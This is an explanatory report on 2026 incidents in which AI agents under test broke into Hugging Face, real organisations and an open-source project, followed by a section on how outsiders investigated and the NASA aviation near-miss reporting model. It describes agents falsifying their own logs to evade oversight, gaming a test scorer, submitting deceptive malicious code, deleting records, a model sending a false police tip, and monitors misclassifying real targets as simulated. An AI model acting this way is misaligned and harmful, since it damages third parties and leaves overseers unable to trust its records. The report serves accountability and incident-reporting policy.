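Each company had part of the explanation. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face confirmed that two of them matched credentials it had already replaced. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server. If both companies had been sending technical details to the same trusted recipient, someone might have connected the evidence sooner, perhaps by 17 July, when OpenAI was asking about the breach as a worried customer. The attack was over by then, but Hugging Face would have been certain of the explanation a few days earlier, and the agents still running at OpenAI would have been stopped sooner.

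NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, published on 23 July, reported that Hugging Face did not learn who was behind the intrusion until that week. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted on 24 July that neither company had given the exact date of the attack, even after OpenAI's announcement. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that the company was still investigating. An early notice cannot include everything, but other developers running similar tests needed to know what to look for, and most of the detail did not come until August.

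### The terms of the outside inquiry

Before the inquiry began, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate the worst cases of agent misbehaviour and establish which models took part, under what conditions and with what safeguards, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let in two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They called the result an independent investigation, but judged by who controlled scope, access and publication, it was a commissioned assessment with unusually good access to some of the evidence.

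OpenAI chose the investigators, in the sense that nobody could enter without its invitation. Hugging Face had no say in the terms.

As in its other assessments, METR took free model credits but no fee. The team used about $400,000 worth of credits, mostly to read the records. This arrangement gave OpenAI some control over the work, because the company also limited how fast the team could use the models. OpenAI raised that limit tenfold over the three visits, which the team said helped greatly.

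The limits on scope shaped the inquiry more. OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, from when agents first gained administrator control of the server to the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Almost every record the team read was from 7 July or later, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. These dates are reasonable for a study of the attack itself, but they exclude the May sighting and the 19 July takeover of OpenAI's own systems.

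The agreement also listed seven questions. Six resembled questions in METR's earlier proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was worth asking because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. The list left out three of METR's questions: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

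OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were out of scope too. The 27 June alert fell within the agreed dates, but no agreed question covered why staff let the run continue, which was the most important human decision in the case. Wijk and colleagues investigated the agents' conduct in detail, but readers have only OpenAI's word for what the people supervising them did.

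### Three visits and a growing set of records

OpenAI originally planned for the team to spend two days on site. On that first visit, the team received about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team also received 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, many of them fragments of larger files, but most of the entries arrived late on the final day.

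The team doubted that the transcripts were complete. On 3 August it proposed a broader set, but agreed to continue with the existing transcripts if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the full set would have taken much longer. During a second two-day visit, the team traced a sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them and concluded that most of the agents' activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the agents' activity.

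OpenAI then invited the team back for two more days and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search, some of which the team already had. The team tested this set by picking 100 messages at random and looking for their authors. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. The team estimated that the final records covered a little over 90% of the activity on the main board.

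On the third visit, the team discovered that agents had altered the records of some of their own actions. If the inquiry had ended on schedule, without the extra visits, its report would have missed this and been based on a minority of the activity. OpenAI deserves credit for sharing more than it had agreed to, and for producing the 30% figure that showed how incomplete its first selection was. But the team could only ask for the rest. A less helpful developer could have ended the inquiry on 31 July, and the report would have been much weaker.

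The team interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth, but could not search the company's systems directly or question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers had also lost access to that model. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents broke into systems that might have let them edit it. Wijk and colleagues thought tampering with that copy was unlikely but could not rule it out. An investigator with the power to secure evidence could decide for itself what to preserve, though it could do little about what agents had already done.

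### Using one of the suspects to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so three people could not read them in six days. They relied on analysis agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved in the breach. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages.

Wijk and colleagues report that their analysis agents made several mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's attempt to submit malicious code under an innocent label without making clear that this was deceptive. Another analysis agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the third agent's account might have overstated the problem, since the other agents had approved the submission.

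The team did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Critics found the reliance on the model the most alarming part of the method, because the method would fail if the model were deliberately protecting other copies of itself. Using another company's model, or one that anyone can download and inspect, would reduce that risk, though the different models might still make similar mistakes. The team believed that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI help. More people and more time, which OpenAI controlled, would have reduced that dependence.

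### Edits and the fear of not being asked back

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the team could describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. Between 1 and 21 August the team sent OpenAI six versions of its report, and OpenAI replied with four rounds of comments or redactions. The company removed material, and its feedback also led the team to change the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

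The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. This protects readers against undisclosed cuts, but it doesn't show them how a passage read before any change of tone.

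Both reports came out on the same day. OpenAI had read the team's drafts and used the findings in its own report. The team had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it, so it had no chance to dispute OpenAI's version before the public read it.

The plainest evidence of the developer's influence is a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. They added that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. They said this awareness affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

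That admission makes the report more trustworthy in one way, since the team could have left it out. It also shows how a developer can influence a report without asking for anything. Readers cannot tell which sentences the fear affected, and the authors may not be sure either.

### What the inquiry added to OpenAI's account

The outside team established the scale of the coordination, counting about 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes the same activity without these totals, so a reader could think that a handful of agents had caused most of the trouble.

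The two reports also differ on motive. OpenAI describes an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding one another. The agents mainly sought information from Hugging Face about the automated scorer, which they believed would disqualify answers obtained by cheating.

This changes which repair looks adequate. Better protection for the answers would remove much of the temptation for agents seeking them, but these agents already had the answers. They broke into another company to defeat a check on their conduct that OpenAI was not running. They believed the check existed because of their reading of a research paper about the test.

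The reports are hardest to reconcile on log tampering. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to alter their logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts OpenAI had given them, or about 7%. All the falsifications they found were small tests, but they warned that they might have missed more skilful ones. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different log from the one the team received. Neither report establishes whether the logs were different, which a regulator relying on them would need to know.

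The team searched every transcript for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. It found between three and six, none of which did so. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and another concluded that it had no way to report outside its environment. Some agents instead raised concerns on the message board, which only other agents read. A developer could give agents a way to contact a person, but because so few considered reporting, this would probably achieve little unless training also taught them to use it.

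### Was it a good precedent?

Wijk and colleagues believe the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". They had access to a live investigation within days of OpenAI's public statement. They were given over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and staff answered their questions. No authority made OpenAI provide any of this. Without the inquiry, the public would have had only the company's account of its agents' motives, and no good reason to doubt it.

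In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls the breach a major warning shot that might be the last. If she is right, findings that arrive within weeks could matter more than a thorough investigation that takes two years.

Critics of the terms thought the team was too small, the date range too narrow and the forbidden questions too important to exclude. Some argued that a report the developer could redact should not be called independent. Another objection was that the team should have publicly withdrawn because its records began after the agents had learned to coordinate, so it could not trace the behaviour to its origin.

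Withdrawing would have put pressure on OpenAI, which had more to lose once people knew that outsiders were involved, but it would also have deprived the public of the findings on motive and altered records. Staying was probably the right choice for three people who had no power to compel anything. But the critics are right that an outside report can make a company's whole response seem more credible, including the parts no outsider examined.

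Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejects the idea that trade secrets justify such tight control. In the institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property. Her argument is stronger against OpenAI's broad right to remove anything non-public than against withholding technical details that would help someone repeat the attack.

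The precedent is valuable if later developers treat these terms as a minimum, but it could do harm if they treat them as sufficient, because a company could then invite respected researchers to study its agents without letting them examine its managers' decisions. If developers had to admit investigators, the team would no longer fear deterring the next invitation.

### What changed, and who can check it

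OpenAI says it has expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. OpenAI expects those staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default of 27 June, when the run continued unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviours staff must escalate and who may halt or restart a test.

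These changes address the failures in the timeline well. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But it made the estimate after learning what to look for, and Wijk and colleagues could not test it because repairs were outside their scope. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings, but they worked for the company and its lawyers. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the company's safety practices. The new escalation rules call for telling affected parties "where appropriate", and the published plan names no outside body to receive reports of near misses.

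State attorneys general began to intervene before the August reports appeared. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that attorneys general in other states had asked it to preserve documents. A subpoena can compel OpenAI to hand over the staff messages of 27 June, which the outside team had no mandate to examine.

After the breach, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, asked OpenAI whether it knew of any similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue the same question because their agreement excluded it. In September another case came to light, in which OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki. Fortune (2026) reported that the European Commission had received OpenAI's incident report on the hijacking but would not say when.

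## Test incidents that Anthropic and outside evaluators found late

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to search its own records for similar cases. By October, Anthropic had disclosed four break-ins and a group of milder incidents, some of them months old when it found them.

### What each search turned up

On Thursday 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It halted all such tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July. In each incident, a model doing a hacking exercise had entered a real organisation's systems. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between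 Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the test environment, had left the connection open.

The earliest of the three incidents dated from April, so its detection lag was about three months. The notification lag was only three days for the organisations Anthropic could reach, which it contacted on Monday 27 July. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* that two of the three organisations answered and neither had noticed anything. A reporting system that relied on complaints from victims would have received none from these two.

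Anthropic called its review proactive, which is fair because no victim had complained. But Anthropic also said OpenAI's announcement had prompted the search, which found victims who had not known they were affected.

In September, Anthropic (2026) reported a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. The July search had relied on AI agents and missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while collecting records for METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including those from training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others of "similar or worse severity".

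That wording did not rule out less serious cases, and Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, described several. Claude models had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, exploited a basic software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

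| Search | What prompted it | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | OpenAI's announcement | 141,006 cybersecurity test runs | Three break-ins, the earliest from April |
| August | Gathering transcripts for METR | Runs the July search had missed | A fourth break-in, from January |
| By 9 September | The fourth break-in | About 481 million transcripts | Nothing else as severe |
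| Published 9 October | An internal review | Tests and internal use | Visa applications, a false police tip and other unintended actions |

The July search was for models that had reached the internet when they should have had no connection. It would not have found a model that filled in a form on a website it had permission to visit, even if filling in that form was inappropriate.

The visa applications show how such a gap can let an incident recur. A model filed one application through the US State Department's website in May and 19 more followed in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The department had processed none of them when Anthropic found them. Anyone who had spotted the May application at the time could have changed the test before August. The other 19 arrived after Anthropic had begun reviewing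 its records and tightening its cybersecurity tests.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking an automated test in which it invented and performed tasks on randomly selected web pages. It reached a site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia and sent the police a false tip, posing as someone who might have seen a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic's account as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model therefore crossed an implicit limit, and a developer that read its reporting duties narrowly could have left the event unreported.

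Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to the police statement in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The two sides met the next day, and Anthropic published its report the day after that. The police therefore waited 81 days to hear about the tip:

$$\underbrace{72}_{\text{detection lag}} + \underbrace{9}_{\text{notification lag}} = 81 \text{ days}$$

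Nine days is slow for telling the police about false evidence in a murder case, but almost nine-tenths of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. A law that required notice within a day of discovery would have reduced the wait to 73 days. Weekly checks of the test's records would have reduced it to at most 16 days, even if Anthropic had still taken nine days to call.

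The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though the actual delay was closer to three months. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam. Nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

Anthropic said the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". The tip had minimal impact because a spam filter in Philadelphia blocked it, and no precaution of Anthropic's contributed. If the filter had let it through, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist. The police similarly said that their own safeguards did not make the deception less serious.

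Anthropic shut down the test and added a validation step for future ones. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Access will stay off until Anthropic confirms that its monitoring reliably catches this kind of behaviour.

### From operational error to biased reasoning

Anthropic's explanation of the break-ins changed substantially between July and September. In July it judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs a model during a test). In its view, the models had attacked real systems because a faulty set-up led them to believe that everything they encountered was simulated. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it recognised a real target.

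By 31 August Anthropic also blamed the models. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described, alongside the operational failure, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness. A model with biased reasoning interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. A reckless model keeps trying to finish its task even when this could cause harm.

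The September findings came partly from resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a point in the transcript and change the evidence it sees. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the systems were simulated, stronger hints that they were real should have stopped it. The hints made it more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Researchers also showed the same evidence, piece by piece and without context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

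The model that had stopped its attack continued on most other attempts when Anthropic resampled it, so its restraint, which had seemed reassuring, may have been luck. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had taken credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September, Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records.

Anthropic conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It published six days after finding the incidents, and it attributed the error to its wish to disclose quickly. Haste explains why the evidence was thin, but Anthropic did not need to offer a diagnosis to disclose quickly. It could have published the dates and damage and said that the cause was unknown.

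The first diagnosis was also more convenient for Anthropic. The company can correct a network setting in an afternoon, but biased reasoning is a flaw in the product, and in September Anthropic still had not definitively identified its root cause. Nothing suggests that Anthropic knew its first account was wrong, and it corrected the account itself within six weeks. But even a sincere developer can settle too easily on the most convenient explanation. Whoever receives a developer's first report should treat the stated cause as provisional and require an update on both the cause and the facts.

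### Who was supposed to read the logs?

Outsiders questioned the July diagnosis before Anthropic withdrew it. On 10 August, 22 members of the House of Representatives sent Amodei 17 questions, in a letter released by Rep. Casar's office (2026). In one, they cited Anthropic's own research showing that models' written reasoning often omits what drives their behaviour, and asked how transcripts alone could support the company's conclusion. The letter may not have caused the later correction, but the members found the central weakness in the diagnosis within 11 days, using public information.

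The members also asked Anthropic to release the logs. They wanted to know why Irregular had not detected the incidents, what its logging and monitoring rules were, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review them.

Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient, saying that the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual activity before 23 July, whether the companies had collected network logs, and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". By his account, Anthropic had confirmed that the April incident went undetected for about three months, and had said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented all three break-ins. Casar said outsiders could not test that claim about the safeguards without the logs.

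In July, Anthropic wrote that it and Irregular could both have reviewed "transcripts or network logs more thoroughly", which suggests that some network logs existed. On 31 August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had overlooked evaluations in its security work, especially those run by third parties. It had monitored some high-risk tests live, but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic did not say in either statement which person or team was responsible for reading the other transcripts. Each company can easily assume that the other is watching when one supplies the model and the other supplies the test environment.

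Casar had also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic disclosed the fourth, along with results from the experiments that its reply had mentioned only briefly.

More monitoring will not find every incident. Anthropic tested several monitors on the old incidents and found that its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. But a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated, as the model had. Network records would help here, since they show a connection to a real company even when the model's reasoning treats it as simulated.

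Anthropic has since asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to block internet access by default, check the set-up before each test, tell the model what it may not touch, and monitor it live. If a model goes out of bounds, the monitor should alert a person and end the test. The published practices do not specify whom that person should then tell.

### METR's inquiry

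Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement. METR could examine all four break-ins, read transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins, and talk to employees, who were allowed to share confidential information. The agreement ran for eight weeks, and the two could extend it if both agreed. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

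These terms are much better than those of the OpenAI inquiry, in which three people had six days on site and a narrow range of dates. Access to earlier transcripts matters most, because METR can look for precursors that Anthropic's own searches missed. METR's assessment was still commissioned, since Anthropic chose to invite METR and had to agree to any extension.

METR appears not to have published a report on the four break-ins by early December, although eight weeks from the September announcement would have ended on 4 November. It published related work in October, including a three-week stress test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues assessed only Anthropic's risk report and is separate from the inquiry into the break-ins. Until METR publishes its report, most of the public account of the break-ins comes from Anthropic.

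### The UK institute's own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in late July. During a cybersecurity exercise, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, including an attempt to trick the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases had come close to causing it.

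AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) dates the activity to 25–28 July. On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system by an unusual route, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Detection took about three days, compared with months for Anthropic's break-ins, mainly because somebody was watching the network. AISI still considered this too slow, because it had relied on general security monitoring and had no system for monitoring the test as it ran.

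Unlike Anthropic, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had judged this acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that decision soon enough. A government tester can evidently make the same kind of mistake as a developer, so an independent reporting channel should accept reports about evaluators as well as from them.

Anthropic knew by 24 July that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems during a test. AISI's trouble began the next day, mostly with the same model. Anthropic's July report does not mention warning AISI before publication. A private channel that alerted every organisation testing Mythos 5 without its usual safeguards could have reached AISI in time. AISI might not have acted on the warning, though, since it had not cut off internet access after OpenAI's public announcement four days earlier.

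AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. It had already notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, and worked with GitHub to tell the users the agents had contacted. It also began auditing past tests for similar behaviour and planned an outside review by METR.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on 23 October alongside a separate report from AISI, which allows readers to check one against the other. AISI counted unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one of those 10 involved an OpenAI model. Anthropic counted nine such runs for Mythos 5, so the totals agree.

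Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt by developers to show off powerful new products. AISI's report gives some reason to doubt this, since the institute has no model to sell and the report embarrassed it.

### When both sides publish

*Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October test in which the evaluation firm Trajectory Labs gave frontier agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, where they tried to break in and impersonated Epoch's staff. Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, but they returned to the real one twice. Nobody was harmed. Both organisations published reports on the same day in November.

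Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed three minimum standards for organisations that test AI agents:

- obtain informed consent before testing
- monitor actively during the test
- report fully afterwards

The test that produced the false police tip would have failed the first two standards, because nobody asked the Philadelphia police for permission to test a model on their website or stopped the model before it submitted the tip. Getting consent would be impractical for a test that picks web pages at random, which is a good reason to run such tests on copies. The third standard fills the gap in Anthropic's practices for outside testers, but Neely's summary of it gives no recipient or deadline for the report.

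Neely argues that knowing the other side would publish did more than any law to keep both organisations honest. This is plausible, because a tester knows what it told the agents and can read their reasoning, while the target knows what reached its systems and what damage followed, so each can contradict the other on the part it saw. In the Philadelphia case, for example, the police gave the dates of discovery and notification in their statement, and took a much harsher view of the delay than Anthropic did.

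Neely concedes that two reports are weak evidence for a general rule and that both organisations had reputations to protect. The comparison with shipping, where insurers funded safety records long before governments required them, also depends on those insurers standing to lose money if the records were wrong. No one with a similar financial stake demanded an accurate account from Trajectory or Epoch.

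A second account also requires the affected party to know that something happened. The companies that Claude broke into had not noticed, and Anthropic withheld their names to protect them. It also withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly at their request. A confidential recipient of incident reports could have collected accounts from all of them without naming them publicly, and compared each account with Anthropic's.

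## Confidential near-miss reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles Airport, outside Washington, when a controller cleared it for the approach without giving a minimum altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, an altitude that was safe only closer to the airport, and the aircraft hit a mountain in Virginia. The crash killed all 85 passengers and seven crew members, according to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328* by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator.

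About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach, but missed the high ground and landed safely. The pilots reread their chart, realised that they had descended too soon, and told United. That January, the airline had started a programme that let pilots report anonymously without fear of punishment by the company. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report (1975), United contacted the FAA's tower at Dulles and asked several of its own pilots to read the chart. All of them read it correctly, so United made no recommendation to the FAA. It sent its crews a notice telling them to review the other minimum altitudes before starting down, but did not send it to TWA.

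The airlines did fail to share a warning, as NASA's histories of aviation reporting describe, but TWA already knew about the hazard. It had written to the FAA in July 1970 that approach clearances without an altitude were potentially disastrous. That December the FAA issued a notice telling controllers to guard against misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice the following June. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known pilots might misread such a clearance. A report of United's near miss would have given FAA headquarters fresh evidence, but a reporting channel could not have made the FAA act on it. The same problem recurred with the collision over Washington in January 2025.

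### Why the FAA turned to NASA

Witnesses at the Safety Board's hearing said that pilots and controllers kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment. In May 1975 the FAA therefore opened its own reporting programme and promised to waive penalties for most people who reported promptly. But a pilot who reported flying too low would be admitting it to the agency that could suspend their licence. William Reynard, who later directed NASA's system, writes in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* that the aviation community had misgivings about giving such sensitive information to the agency that enforced the rules.

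The FAA asked NASA to take over. NASA had no power to punish pilots, and it wanted the reports for its research on human error. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. According to NASA's *ASRS Celebrates Its 20th Birthday* (1996), the FAA pays for the system and grants the protection from penalties, while NASA sets policy and runs it. In its first quarter, the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts, and the FAA and others responded to 108 of those alerts, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

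### What happens to a report

Suppose a first officer misreads a chart, descends 400 feet too low and climbs back before anyone is in danger. The officer can report this on an online form or mail a paper one free of charge. An identity strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.

Two analysts read each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are active or retired pilots, retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline. If a report describes a crime, NASA sends it to the Department of Justice and the FAA with the reporter's name still attached. It sends accident reports, also with the name attached, to the National Transportation Safety Board and the FAA.

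An analyst who wants to know more, such as why the first officer looked at the wrong line of the chart, can telephone the reporter. The call has to come before NASA stamps the identity strip with the date and sends it back, because NASA keeps no copy. Analysts also remove other people's names, the airline and the flight number. Even without these details, an unusual aircraft at a small airport could identify the pilot. NASA (2021) describes de-identification as case-by-case work that needs people with operational experience.

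Analysts combine reports of the same event into one record, code it by type and put it in a public database. NASA then destroys the originals. NASA records the basic category of every report, but fewer than 20% enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Reports left out of the database can still contribute to an alert.

When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends a de-identified alert to whoever can fix it. In 2023, it issued one about GIPPER, a navigation beacon where aircraft may circle while they wait. Pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the circuit. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy, told the Chicago control centre and scheduled corrected charts for 5 October. The fault resembled the one behind Flight 514, because a pilot and a controller could each have followed their own chart and expected the aircraft to do different things.

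NASA could not have ordered that correction. It can only relay the hazard and ask for an answer.

### The penalty waiver

Returning the identity strip protects the first officer's name, and the strip also serves as a receipt. If the FAA learns about the low descent some other way, perhaps from radar records, it may still find that the first officer broke a rule. But under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it will not impose a civil penalty or suspend the person's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

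- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or conduct that revealed a lack of qualification or competency.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation of aviation law or regulations during the five years before the event.
- The person proves that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have.

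Air traffic controllers covered by a separate reporting programme follow that programme's terms instead.

As a second protection, FAA regulations bar the agency from using an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Reynard calls this protection essential, but thinks a reporting system could conceivably succeed without the waiver of penalties. The FAA offered a broader waiver in 1976 and narrowed it in 1979. Reynard thinks keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system, because the FAA also had to enforce its rules.

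Separating NASA from the FAA makes these promises easier to believe. If the FAA received the reports, a pilot would have to trust every official who read one to ignore it when a case came up, including officials appointed years later. Because the reports go to NASA, the FAA never sees the pilot's admission. Once NASA has returned the strip, it cannot name the reporter even under pressure, and the reporter can decide whether to show the strip to anyone. According to the FAA's 2021 circular, nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

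The FAA funds the reporting system that NASA runs, and could cut the system's budget if its alerts embarrassed the FAA. But funding the system does not entitle the FAA to see the names of people who file reports. A committee drawn from across the aviation community also advises NASA, which gives those people a way to object to changes.

### What the numbers can and cannot show

The system has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That is about one alert for every 280 reports. It now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its early days, though in February 2026 it received 8,846 and issued 36 alerts.

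NASA also credits the reports with contributing to wider changes, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight. It concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented, so individual corrections, such as the one to the GIPPER charts, are firmer evidence of its value than any estimate of lives saved.

The number of reports doesn't show how dangerous flying is, because people choose whether to report. If one airport had 200 near misses in a year and pilots reported 20% of them, while another had 100 and pilots reported 60%, NASA would receive 40 reports about the first airport and 60 about the second. The first would look safer despite having twice as many near misses.

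The real figures can mislead in the same way. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, but the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. The waiver also gives pilots a reason to report violations that the FAA might discover, so those violations may be overrepresented. The FAA adds that nobody verifies most reports, and that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. One accurate report is still enough to reveal a hazard such as two charts that disagree. The FAA considers the data useful for identifying hazards and precursors, but advises against using it to measure trends.

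A fall in reports is especially hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in a programme shared by its members, fewer than the year before. The foundation saw "encouraging signs of effective safety mitigations" in the drop, but plans to check whether people have grown tired of reporting. A regulator that rewarded AI developers for a fall in reported near misses would face the same ambiguity and give them a reason to report less.

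### Programmes run by the airlines

The foundation's programme is an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), which many individual airlines also run. Employees report to their own company under an agreement between the airline, the union and the FAA, and representatives of all three review the reports together. The FAA grants limited immunity here too, but because it takes part in the reviews, employees have to rely on the written agreement and their union for protection. Pilots who report to NASA can instead rely on the FAA never seeing their names.

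An airline-run programme can often do more with a report than an outside one. The airline knows its routes, aircraft and training, so it can investigate an event and change a procedure without persuading an outside body to act. It may also hear about problems too specific to that airline to interest anyone else.

NASA's *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* describes the weaknesses of company-run programs. Fear of legal liability can make employees less candid, and a company may be tempted to suppress information that makes it look bad or helps a competitor. If the company doesn't share its reports, other airlines can't learn from them, as happened after United's near miss in 1974. NASA was defending its own model, but its remedy lets airlines keep theirs. Most ASAPs support sharing their data with NASA, so one report can prompt both a repair at the airline and a warning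 to everyone else.

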